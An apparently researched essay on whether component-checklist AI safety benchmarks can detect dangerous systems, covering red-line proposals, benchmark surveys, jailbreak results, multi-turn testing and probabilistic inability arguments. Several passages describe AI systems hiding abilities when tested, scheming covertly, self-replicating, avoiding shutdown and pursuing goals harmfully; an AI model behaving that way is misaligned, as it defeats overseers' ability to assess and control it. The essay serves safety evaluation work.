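# Component-based AI safety benchmarks: can they identify a dangerous system before its components are known?

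## Safety benchmarks and the objection that danger must be defined first

An AI benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. It has a fixed set of tasks, a scoring rule and a procedure that others can repeat, so that scores from different laboratories can be compared. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a well-known example. Research groups ran their programs on the same pictures and compared how many each program labelled correctly. The introductory text *Benchmarks* compares benchmarks to units of length. A bridge design written in "three royal cubits" was little use to builders in a region with a different cubit, and a beam cut slightly too short could bring the bridge down.

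Benchmarks are only one way to evaluate a system. Barnes's *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* treats the cheap, automatic test that quickly returns a number as one kind of evaluation among others. An evaluation can also take experts several weeks and end in a written judgement. Benchmarks are somewhat less thorough than that, but they are faster and their results are easier to compare.

Most benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as translate a text, write working code or solve a mathematical problem. A safety benchmark measures something related to harm. It may test for a trait people want, such as truthfulness, or for an ability they fear, such as breaking into computers, where a high score is a bad sign. Safety and capability benchmarks are not cleanly separate. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested empirically whether scores on common safety benchmarks correlate with general capability.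 The concern is that if a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety.

Many safety benchmarks are component checklists, which list separate hazards, skills or behaviours and score each one. These checklists are easy to build, run and report. It is harder to establish whether they can identify a dangerous system when nobody yet knows what the danger consists of, and the argument over this depends on what a few terms mean.

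### Terms

A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. A car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour has the capability for reckless speed, while its owner's habit of keeping to the limit is a propensity. A dangerous capability is one that would allow severe harm if someone used or misdirected it, whether or not the system tends to use it.

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is the model together with its tools, the software that runs it as an agent (a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal), its permissions and any other agents it works with. The same model can do more in one system than in another, just as an engine that goes nowhere on a test bench can drive a fuelled lorry across a continent.

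Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. Just as a slow lap may be due to the car or the driver, a low benchmark score may be due to a weak model or poor elicitation.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to serious harm when conditions around it are unfavourable. Worn brakes are a hazard even on a flat, empty road where they cause no accident. A red line is a stated limit on capability or behaviour that should trigger a fixed response, such as a halt, when crossed. The legal blood-alcohol limit is a red line for drivers, who face a penalty for exceeding it regardless of how drunk they seem.

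### The case for safety benchmarks

The dispute over checklists can be traced to *Race to the Top* (Duan, 2022), an essay Isabella Duan published on her blog on 3 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A summary appeared the next day on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk. Duan argued that benchmarks were everywhere in machine learning but still rare in AI safety, and that building them should be a high priority. Safety benchmarks are no longer rare (one later survey covers 210), but her reasoning still explains why people want them.

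According to the Effective Altruism Forum summary of *Race to the Top*, safety benchmarks could let researchers track the field's progress and put resources into the most productive work, and could give them a professional reason to work on safety problems at all. The summary mentions researchers in China in particular. According to the full essay, a shared technical contest would give them a non-political way into safety work.

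Benchmarks also help with oversight because they give outsiders something to check. An auditor without any quantitative measure has to rely on discretion, which fails when the auditor is incompetent, has its own interests, or competes for clients by lowering its standards.

The title refers to a third mechanism. AI companies compete for prestige as well as revenue, and benchmarks influence what the field finds impressive. If that came to include a widely accepted safety score, competition would push companies towards safety. Duan did not expect companies to arrange this themselves, because one that cares only about prestige and revenue would prefer a vague benchmark, or none, to a good one that forced it to spend more. Governments and independent bodies might have better motives but lacked the technical skill. Money was the smaller obstacle. By the essay's rough estimate, a modern benchmark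 takes two or three researchers less than a year and costs about $30,000.

The essay warns that benchmarks "rot". Models reach saturation, scoring so high that the test no longer separates safe ones from dangerous ones, and the problem itself may change while the test stays the same. A naive honesty test, for example, penalises models that lie obviously, so it selects for models that are either honest or good at hiding dishonesty, with no way of telling which. Duan therefore advises designers to name a benchmark after the particular property it measures and to keep the word "safety" out of the name.

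Even so, the essay concludes that a bad benchmark is probably better than none, because critics can find fault with it and it brings hidden disagreements into the open. This conclusion is less secure than the rest. The essay also warns that a deceptive model could score well on a poor test and keep the public's trust, and that companies could use an outdated test to play down concerns. It calls these outcomes very unlikely because a benchmark must get several things right before anyone adopts it, but it offers no data to support this argument about adoption.

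One of the essay's precedents for competing over safety is a contest run by an association of Finnish construction employers, in which inspectors visited building sites unannounced. More than 70% of sites took part, and the contest prevented an estimated 4,000 accidents and three deaths a year. But building inspectors can work from a list because they know from long experience how people get hurt on sites. There is no comparable record for an AI that escapes human control.

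### The objection

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the essay complained that such benchmarks "itemize AI as if it will have known, concrete components". The reader argued that people need a clear definition of bad AI before they can tell which AI is not bad, and proposed composing a self-sustaining runaway AI in the abstract, then working backwards to see which of its pieces already exist. The reader was returning to the subject after many years and knew that a large literature existed, but wanted a shorter, plainer answer to the question "where is the AI redline?"

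Alignment researchers were already used to working backwards from a feared outcome. *Safetywashing* describes this tradition, which derives concrete research problems from high-level risks, and another that fixes flaws in present systems as they appear. The paper warns that either can lead researchers to problems that general capability gains would solve anyway, so starting from an abstract danger does not by itself guarantee that the resulting test measures it.

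Asked later whether the search had succeeded, the reader said no and sketched an answer instead. It is a combination of three properties. The software would be

- capable of self-replication, sustainability or improvement;
- capable of eluding human control;
- capable of doing harm.

The reader thought that none of the three criteria was sufficient alone, but that together they described a problem everyone could recognise. Ordinary cases support the first point. Backup software copies itself across a company's computers, but an administrator can delete every copy. A weather balloon that slips its rope has escaped control but harms nobody. An industrial press can kill, but it stops when someone cuts the power. The reader wanted to rank "assemblages" of AI by the three criteria, not by how "smart" they are.

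Two features of the wording matter for any test based on it. The first property joins three different abilities with slashes. A program may copy itself without being able to pay for the computers it runs on, and a program that improves itself may never make a copy. Researchers have since defined part of this cluster more strictly as autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability of a system to fund, install and maintain copies of itself and to cope with obstacles without human help. The second feature is that all three properties are capabilities rather than propensities, so a system that could do all these things would count as dangerous even if it never showed any tendency to do them.

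Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, at one time used a similar combination. *The Problem* quotes the company as associating its safety level ASL-4 with AI that can unambiguously replicate, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. This wording overlaps considerably with the forum proposal, but it lists resources instead of harm. An AI that nobody can switch off and that keeps acquiring money and computers is presumably alarming enough before it has hurt anyone.

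The reader also had doubts about the proposal, thinking that many existing systems already replicate, do harm and behave with some intelligence, so everything becomes a matter of degree. A computer worm fits the description fairly well because it copies itself, resists removal and does damage. A yes-or-no test of the three properties would classify old malware as dangerous, so the reader asked for a visual ranking of all systems.

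The reader's harder doubt was about what counts as a system. "Is a hostile government a system?" the reader asked, noting that a government is fairly intelligent and replicates itself. Testers face the same problem with AI models. A model stored on a disk does nothing, but the same model with a payment account, rented servers and a person willing to solve the occasional identity check might keep itself running for a long time. Whether it has the first property depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary, which the three criteria don't specify.

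The reader also drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. Few people know how much fissile material a bomb needs, yet governments still try to enforce that limit, so the reader suggested that an AI red line might not need to be public knowledge either. Fissile material is easier to monitor, though, because inspectors can weigh it.

Others want a threshold for practical reasons. In the forum exchange *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one commenter argues that anyone who hopes to slow or restrict AI needs some way to define thresholds. In January 2026, two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched TakeOverBench, a website that closely resembles the ranking the LessWrong reader asked for. Otto (2026), in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, presented it as a measure of how far off an AI takeover is.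 The site describes several takeover scenarios and links each to the capabilities it would require. This is close to working backwards from the scenarios, but the capabilities come from a list of nine that a group of researchers drew up in 2023. The site's makers acknowledge that takeover scenarios have had hardly any scientific analysis and that nobody has yet settled which capabilities have which red lines in each scenario.

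### The worry about durability

Another commenter under the same post strongly agreed with Duan and asked how to make safety benchmarks that last and resist "goodharting". The term comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. For example, if a school drills its pupils for one exam, their marks stop reflecting what they know. The commenter's reading list included work on learning agents that performed perfectly in their training environments but failed dangerously in new ones, and work showing that random testing can miss rare catastrophic failures.

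Two years later, the commenter added a note that the reply no longer represented their views. They wrote that even at the time they had been diplomatic about how "really really hard" it is to make a benchmark that people can trust far beyond the cases it tests. They suggested that much other safety research, such as the study of models' internal workings and the theory of agents, amounts to an attempt at a durable benchmark by other means. The note is weak evidence because it describes a change of mind and gives no new result, but it shows that someone sympathetic to safety benchmarks could come to doubt them for a reason unrelated to missing definitions.

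One speaker in *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is more hopeful and expects benchmarks to survive for as long as people are curious whether AI systems can do something. Another presents the pessimists' case using FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems designed to last. But a safety benchmark has to meet a higher standard than one that satisfies curiosity, because a company relying on an outdated safety test may release a system it should have held back, whereas an outdated mathematics test leaves researchers with less information.

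### Three claims inside the objection

The LessWrong objection runs together three claims that can stand or fall separately.

A checklist can cover only parts that are already known. The weaker form of this objection is that a checklist may leave something out, which few people would dispute. The stronger form is that even a complete list of parts can miss a danger that arises only when the parts work together, or when a model acquires new tools and permissions. The stronger form would be supported if a system did harm, or came close, after its separate scores had indicated no danger. It would be weakened if part scores could be used to predict the behaviour of whole systems reliably.

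According to this objection, danger must be defined before it can be measured. Duan's essay also puts definition first, since a designer has to decide what honesty means before testing for it. The disagreement is therefore about whether to define a particular trait or the dangerous system as a whole. But measurement can also come before definition. People measured temperature with thermometers long before physicists had a settled theory of heat, and the measurements helped to produce the theory. It is less clear whether AI safety researchers can safely learn this way, because some mistakes might be irreversible.

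**A combination of properties can serve as a red line.** Someone could accept the other two claims and still reject this one. The three properties would need tests, and each test would need a threshold because the properties come in degrees. Somebody would have to define the boundaries of the system under test. A red line also requires a response when a system crosses it, and the comment does not propose one.

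## How component checklists are built and what they cover

How people build a checklist partly determines whether it can catch a danger that nobody has named. Most builders choose a taxonomy of hazards, write test items for each hazard, run the model on the items, grade its answers and combine the grades into a score. The best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, puts the evaluation's objectives before these steps, because a test's purpose determines which items belong in it.

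### From a hazard to a score

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers then best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware and software, set up a safety working group in late 2023. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) described the group's trial benchmark in April 2024. The group limited the benchmark to an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and imagined typical, malicious and vulnerable users. It then defined 13 categories of hazard but wrote tests for only seven, so the benchmark could not check models for the other six.

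The group used an engineering standard's definition of "hazard", a "source or situation with a potential for harm". That definition covers a program that copies itself onto other people's servers, but the tests cover only hazards in a chatbot's written replies to prompts.

The group produced 43,090 prompts from templates by combining sentence fragments with different ways of asking. Ten harmful acts and ten ways of asking about them would give a hundred prompts, so a large total partly reflects variety of wording. To publish all the prompts safely, the group left out specialist terms, which it acknowledged made the prompts less effective. If the published prompts later end up in a model's training data, the model can repeat the right answers and keep its weaknesses. The group considered holding back a random portion of the prompts in later versions or delaying their release.

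The group then tested more than a dozen openly available chat models and withheld their names, because it did not want anyone to use v0.5 to judge a real system. It planned a full version for the end of 2024. The successor, AILuminate, is still a list of this kind. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a large set of adversarial prompts, which try to provoke a failure, covering several areas of safety.

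Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many developers use another AI model as the judge. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such judges can favour longer answers and can pass an answer containing harmful information because it also includes a warning.

The last step is to combine the grades, which requires choosing what to reward. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would score highest. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that tries to avoid this. It combines five evaluations and averages two rates, the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the first. Any average can still hide a bad result. For example, a model that scored 99% in six categories and 70% in a seventh would average about 95%.

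The index's taxonomy has five risk areas, but the first version tests only parts of two, cybersecurity and harmful content. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. The announcement of the index begins with recent incidents in which models pursued an assigned goal so persistently that they caused harm. A test of refusals does not measure that behaviour well, because a model can cause such harm while carrying out a request it should accept.

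### What lists do well

A fixed list is easy to repeat. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, explains that results have more sources of variation each time the scope widens, from a model to a system to several agents. Short prompts to a single model avoid most of these sources, but the result applies to a narrow setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested.

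Checklists also let researchers compare models on the same items instead of relying on impressions. Tong and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant tuned for long reasoning, and found the variant more vulnerable on several measures. They also repeated their tests with jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Models in Meta's Llama family had looked robust under direct questioning, but jailbreaks raised their failure rate several-fold, and in some cases by much more. A developer can see from such results which category needs work, and can rerun the same items after fixing it.

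Duan's hope that competition over scores brings improvement has some precedent. MLCommons says that its speed benchmark, MLPerf, helped to make systems almost 50 times faster. But a refusal rate is only a proxy for harm, whereas MLPerf measures speed directly.

### What 210 benchmarks cover

The best evidence on what the lists contain comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026). They coded each benchmark by hand for the kind of risk it detects, how it quantifies that risk, and how its scores relate to the real world. To classify the kind of risk, they placed each benchmark in one of four groups using a risk-management grid, often called the Rumsfeld matrix, that separates awareness of a risk from understanding of it.

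- **Known knowns (170 benchmarks)** are risks that researchers have verified and actively monitor. A typical test uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts.
- **Known unknowns (33)** are risks that people anticipate but do not yet fully understand. These benchmarks typically generate new prompts automatically, to find new ways of triggering a familiar failure.
- **Unknown knowns (5)** are problems that one research community has documented and safety testers rarely look for. An example is the drop in performance when a model meets data unlike its training data.
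- **Unknown unknowns (2)** are behaviours that nobody foresaw. One of the two benchmarks sets several models to interact and watches for effects such as herding.

How much the figure of 170, or 81%, supports the claim that a checklist can cover only known parts depends on what "known" means in the coding. A known known is defined as a risk with evidence behind it, but in practice the reviewers recognised one by its predefined risk type and predetermined triggers, which describe the test as much as the danger. A fixed set of questions about an AI that escapes its developers might well therefore count as "known", although nobody has much experience of such an escape.

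The count supports the weaker form of the claim. The 33 benchmarks in the second group also start from an anticipated danger, which brings the total to 203 of 210. But this is evidence only of what builders usually do. It does not show that a benchmark must start from an anticipated danger, and the two exceptions found unanticipated behaviour through open-ended search. The survey does not test the stronger form of the claim, that a complete list could miss dangers arising from combinations, because Yu and colleagues did not compare scores for parts with the behaviour of whole systems. They also ask readers to treat their exact counts as indicative.

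They also found that only 72 benchmarks (34%) explicitly state their blind spots. With the others, a buyer has to work out alone that a high score on, say, jailbreak resistance does not measure privacy. 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail, so a rude remark and a usable weapon recipe can each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions.

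### From refusal rates to exposure

A pass rate also treats every kind of request as equally common. Yu and colleagues propose correcting for this by multiplying the failure rate by the share of real queries that fall into the category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The example uses the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on a benchmark called AIR 2024. Estimates of how often each type of request occurs come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the self-harm category, the model failed to refuse 2.2% of the prompts, and 0.05% of real queries concerned self-harm. Multiplying the two gives about 11 unrefused requests per million queries. The table shows the published results alongside a recalculation from the same inputs.

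| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The published values for violence and sexual content do not follow from the formula unless the two prevalences are swapped (0.194 × 0.0593 = 0.0115 and 0.152 × 0.0079 = 0.0012). The paper therefore seems to contain a swap, either in the table or in the calculation behind it. In the published figures, violence is the largest exposure, nearly ten times that of sexual content, but the recalculation puts sexual content about six times above violence. The general point still holds, because refusal rates that all lie between 0.8 and 1 correspond to exposures that differ by a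 factor of about 800.

The formula works for harms that people already ask chatbots about every day, but it is much less useful for a new danger. If no request of a certain kind has appeared in the logs, its measured prevalence is zero, and so is the calibrated frequency, no matter how badly the model would respond to one.

The formula also leaves out severity. Yu and colleagues add it in a separate estimate of the cost of copyright violations, which they offer only as an illustration. They start from a failure rate of 0.6% for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and assume that about 1% of queries are relevant, 0.2% of violations lead to legal action, a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and damages average $31,591. Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year, or $10,000 to the nearest order of magnitude. Larger damages or a larger platform would raise the estimate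 a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

They also built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, because they assigned it 59% of use and the Anthropic model 3%. The usage figures are rough, and the AI judge agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled answers. Still, the example shows that two models with the same score can have very different consequences.

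### Single prompts and whole conversations

In 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%), the model answers prompts with no surrounding conversation. Anthropic criticised this practice in a post of 13 November 2026. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its specific capabilities. The three properties that the LessWrong reader proposed are all capabilities, so a safety evaluation under this definition would not test them.

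The criticism is that people rarely extract harmful information with one blunt question. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company as saying that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user plans a romance scam but presents it as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the conversation as a whole reveals the user's intention. Anthropic therefore recommends having a second AI model play the user and adapt to the replies, and failing the tested model if it gives even one inappropriate reply.

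If a model gives a bad reply 2% of the time and each reply is independent of the others, it would score 98% on a single-prompt safety test but fail about 18% of ten-reply conversations. Real conversations may be worse, because the replies are not independent. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safety declined as conversations went on, and that more forceful prompts from the adversary did not appear to be the cause.

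Anthropic also objects to measuring safety by refusal rates. According to Ryan, the company argues that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test without helping people who need it. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to assist with legitimate requests but withhold operational details.

Anthropic bases these recommendations on its experience as a developer and has an interest in how people judge its models, but the survey and the study of long conversations both support the recommendations. Longer conversations make a checklist more realistic but don't change which hazards it covers, since someone still has to think of a hazard such as the romance scam before a simulated user can attempt it.

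### Longer lists

Tong and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for a "foresight deficit", meaning too much attention to known hazards and too little to emerging ones. Their longer checklist, ForesightSafety Bench, was released in February 2026 and has 20 main headings and 94 finer dimensions. Seven headings cover basic safety, such as privacy and hateful content, and eight cover particular industries, such as healthcare and finance. The remaining five cover longer-term concerns, namely robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic risks that include loss of control and self-replication.

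Tong and colleagues tested 22 models. Nearly all did well on basic and industrial safety, and much worse on risky autonomy, science, robots, social behaviour and existential risk. The researchers think this is probably because developers have trained their models against the older categories for longer. If so, checklists help developers fix the listed faults, but a good score on an old category is poor evidence about a new one, because the training that produced the score was specific to the old category.

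A longer list partly addresses the LessWrong objection, because self-replication is now on a checklist and earlier tests that covered only offensive text would have missed it. But a checklist can include only dangers that someone has foreseen, so adding categories cannot cover the unforeseeable threats that the benchmark's makers also worry about. Listing a danger also does not define it, and Tong and colleagues describe the concepts behind the forward-looking categories as still at an early stage, which makes a score in those categories harder to interpret than one for hate speech.

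The choice of headings also affects where researchers put their effort. A forum post, *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?*, ranks more than 30 risks by how badly each needs a new benchmark. It takes each risk's expected severity, which is its probability multiplied by its severity, from a table by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. The post then rates how well existing benchmarks cover the risk, from 0 to 10, and multiplies the expected severity by 10 minus that rating. Loss of control has an expected severity of 30 and a coverage of 7, so its need is 30 × 3, or 90. News feeds that repeat people's existing opinions have an expected severity of 22.5 and a coverage of 0, so their need is 225, the highest in the published table.

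This ranking is fragile because the coverage rating of 7 for loss of control is based on a single Anthropic study of sabotage, described in the post as one of the only papers on the subject. Lowering that rating to 2 would raise the need to 240 and put loss of control first.

A reader of the post found a different kind of gap in the table, which had no entry for AI that speeds up its own development. Such AI would make every other risk more serious as capabilities rose and costs fell. One of the authors agreed and suggested accounting for it by raising the probability of each existing risk, which would not add a row to the table.

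## What scores on the parts say about the whole system

Even if a checklist names every step of a harmful task, its scores cover each step separately, so an evaluator has to infer whether a system can do the whole task. If the system fails a step, the evaluator can argue that it cannot cause the harm. This inability argument works only if the failed step is necessary. An evaluator can also argue that a system that passes every step can carry out the whole task, but this works only if the steps are sufficient.

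In a relay race, for example, a team cannot finish if one runner cannot complete a leg, unless the rules allow a substitute. But four fast runners may still drop the baton, and timing each of them alone would not show whether they can hand it over.

The inability argument needs adequate elicitation and a complete account of the routes to harm, since a step is necessary only if every route passes through it. To argue from success at every step, an evaluator has to show that the list of steps is complete and that the steps work the same way when joined. Elicitation matters less here, because a success proves that the ability exists. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) point out that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

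A system is not shown to be safe just because none of its scores looks alarming. Grey and Segerie give the example of deception and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. Each may look manageable when testers measure it alone, but a model with both could recognise a test and hide its abilities. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), evaluators who look only at capabilities also tend to miss cases in which a strong capability makes one of the system's failings worse.

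### The inability argument step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. AI developers can include an inability argument in theirs, which claims that the system is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), this argument normally starts with a red team, a group that plays the attacker and looks for strategies that users or the AI itself could use to cause such an outcome if nothing restricted the system. The red team then designs proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those strategies. A system that cannot do the proxy tasks should also be unable to carry out the strategies. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on examples of the tasks and shows that it still fails.

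The conclusion depends on three further premises. Fine-tuning must reliably bring out the model's ability. The system must remain incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it. The red team must be about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems that might look for them. The LessWrong reader's objection concerns this third premise, because the argument covers only strategies the team thought of. A sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides the inability claim into several capability red lines and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them. That version works only if every route to serious harm crosses at least one.

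*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this structure to cyberattacks. In one of its scenarios, an AI system helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. If the AI cannot raise a novice's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer can treat the scenario as no concern.

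They divided cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. By definition, every attack is one or the other, but they proposed tests only for conventional attacks, because it may not be possible to foresee attacks that resemble nothing known. For novel attacks they proposed monitoring after release, and they acknowledged that harm might occur faster than the monitors could respond. They also asked how a developer could know that it had identified every relevant scenario, and called this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

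Developers cannot test everything, so the template requires them to test at least the easiest scenarios. A system that fails those is unlikely to succeed at harder ones, provided that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for an AI as for the people who ranked them. The experts who supplied estimates for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had to make a similar assumption, that an AI able to solve one task could also solve every task ranked as easier. The paper acknowledges that models fail some of the easier tasks and solve some of the harder ones, so an AI that fails the easiest scenario might still succeed at a more difficult one.

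### Four steps and one probability

Few scores are a clear pass or fail, so evaluators need a way to combine partial scores. Suppose stealing a company's data takes four steps, and a system tested on each step separately succeeds with the following probabilities. All the numbers are illustrative.

- Mapping the network: 0.9
- Finding the valuable data: 0.8
- Copying it out unnoticed: 0.7
- Writing code that exploits a flaw in the company's software: 0.6

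If the steps are independent, so that success at one has no bearing on success at another, the probability of completing all four is the product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30

Without independence, the four scores fix only a range. The theft succeeds only if the exploit works, so its probability cannot exceed 0.6. It reaches 0.6 if every attempt with a working exploit also succeeds at the other three steps. For the lower limit, consider the failures, which have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The probability that at least one step fails cannot exceed their sum, which is 1. The probability that all four succeed is therefore at least 1 − 1, or 0. It reaches 0 if the failures never coincide, so that each attempt fails at exactly one step. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. For n steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they are:

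max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The same four scores therefore fit a system that never completes the theft and one that completes it in six attempts out of ten. A real system's success rate within that range depends on why it fails. If well-defended companies stop it at every step and careless ones at none, its successes at the different steps occur in the same attempts, and the rate moves towards 0.6. The range from 0 to 0.6 also assumes that the scores stay the same when the system performs the steps in sequence. If clumsy mapping alerts the company's guards, the chance of copying data unnoticed falls below the 0.7 that testers measured from a fresh start, and they have to recalculate the bounds.

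An attacker can also try more than once. With a probability of 0.30 per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The attempts may not be independent either. If 30% of companies have a flaw that the system can always exploit and the rest have none, ten attempts on one company are no more likely to succeed than one. An evaluator who reports only a success rate of 0.30 leaves out how many attempts an attacker gets and whether the attempts fail for the same reason.

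Researchers can check whether scores on the parts predict performance on the whole task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers test the model on subtasks, such as estimating a block's height, use the results to predict how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities, and compare that prediction with its actual performance. A model that falls short has the necessary abilities but does not fully use them, which is a matter of propensity as well as capability. The same comparison on a dangerous task would directly test the claim that part scores can mislead.

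Other researchers use expert judgement to connect scores with risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a pilot study in which experts used results from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, to estimate probabilities. An expert who learns that a model can solve a particular exercise might, for example, raise their estimate of the probability of success at creating malware by 5%. This changes the estimate for one step in a longer chain, and the other steps need their own estimates. The study describes capabilities as indicators of risk rather than measures of it.

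### When the system fails every test

Even when a system scores zero on every part of a task, the result has to be interpreted in light of the number of attempts. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues introduced a method for tasks that an agent almost never completes. They divided a task into ordered milestones and gave the agent ten attempts at each, starting from a prepared position. On one task with four milestones, two early versions of Google's Gemini each failed all 40 attempts.

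Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what 40 failures in a row imply about a long series of attempts. An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would produce that record about 2.5% of the time, so testers who want 97.5% confidence have to allow for an agent that good. How dangerous such an agent would be depends on what it loses when it fails.

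If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass four milestones in a row. The calculated limit on its chance of doing so from any given start is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt, the agent can make 169 attempts before the limit on its chance of finishing exceeds 1%. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit exceeds 1% at the eleventh attempt. The same 40 failures therefore keep the limit within 1% for 169 attempts in the first case and 10 in the second. An agent that saves its work between attempts is closer to the second case.

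Both figures depend on assumptions that the tests do not check. The prepared positions have to resemble those the agent would reach by itself, and there must be no route around a milestone. The agent's chance at each milestone must also never rise above the tested chance, whatever happened earlier in the series. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden common cause breaks this condition. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes both when some fact about the setting is true, which is 10% of the time, and neither otherwise. Tests in fresh settings would give each milestone a 10% chance, which suggests a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, although the real chance is 10%.

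Earlier research on the reliability of engineered systems led to a similar conclusion. If the results for different parts can depend on each other in any way, tests of the parts give no better upper limit than tests of the whole. This follows from the Fréchet bounds, where the upper limit is the score on the weakest step, regardless of the other three scores.

There is some evidence that this matters for AI agents. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. This supports the stronger form of the LessWrong objection, that a complete list of parts can still miss a danger. The support is limited because the finding concerns one family of estimates and does not show how often, or by how much, they are too low.

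### A second route

If better tests showed that the system in the data theft example could not write a working exploit, its score on that step would drop from 0.6 to 0, and the probability of completing the theft by this route would also fall to 0. If no other route existed, this would be a sound inability argument.

Now suppose that the system can also talk an employee into revealing a password, and that this works half the time. The other three steps stay the same. If they are independent, the probability of completing the theft is:

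0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

Ten independent attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success, nearly as high as before. The exploit test is still accurate, but its low score is no longer reassuring because the theft can succeed without an exploit. To rule out the theft, testers would have to find a step on every route that the system fails. A very low score for copying data out unnoticed would be enough, because both routes require that step.

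A new route to harm can open without any change to the model, for example when the model is given an email account that can reach employees. An inability argument for the model alone may therefore fail for a system built around it, even if every score in the original evaluation was correct.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined an argument of this kind. Their safety case concerns a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. One branch, adapted from an argument by Google DeepMind, deals with scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its operators do not share. The branch claims that a scheming AI would need at least basic situational awareness to cause unacceptable harm, and divides that awareness into three parts:

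- knowledge of facts about language models, including how developers train and deploy them and how people oversee them;
- the ability to apply those facts to its current situation in pursuit of its objectives;
- a tendency to seek new information about its deployment and oversight.

If situational awareness requires all three parts, an AI that lacks one of them lacks situational awareness. If a harm requires situational awareness, that AI cannot cause it.

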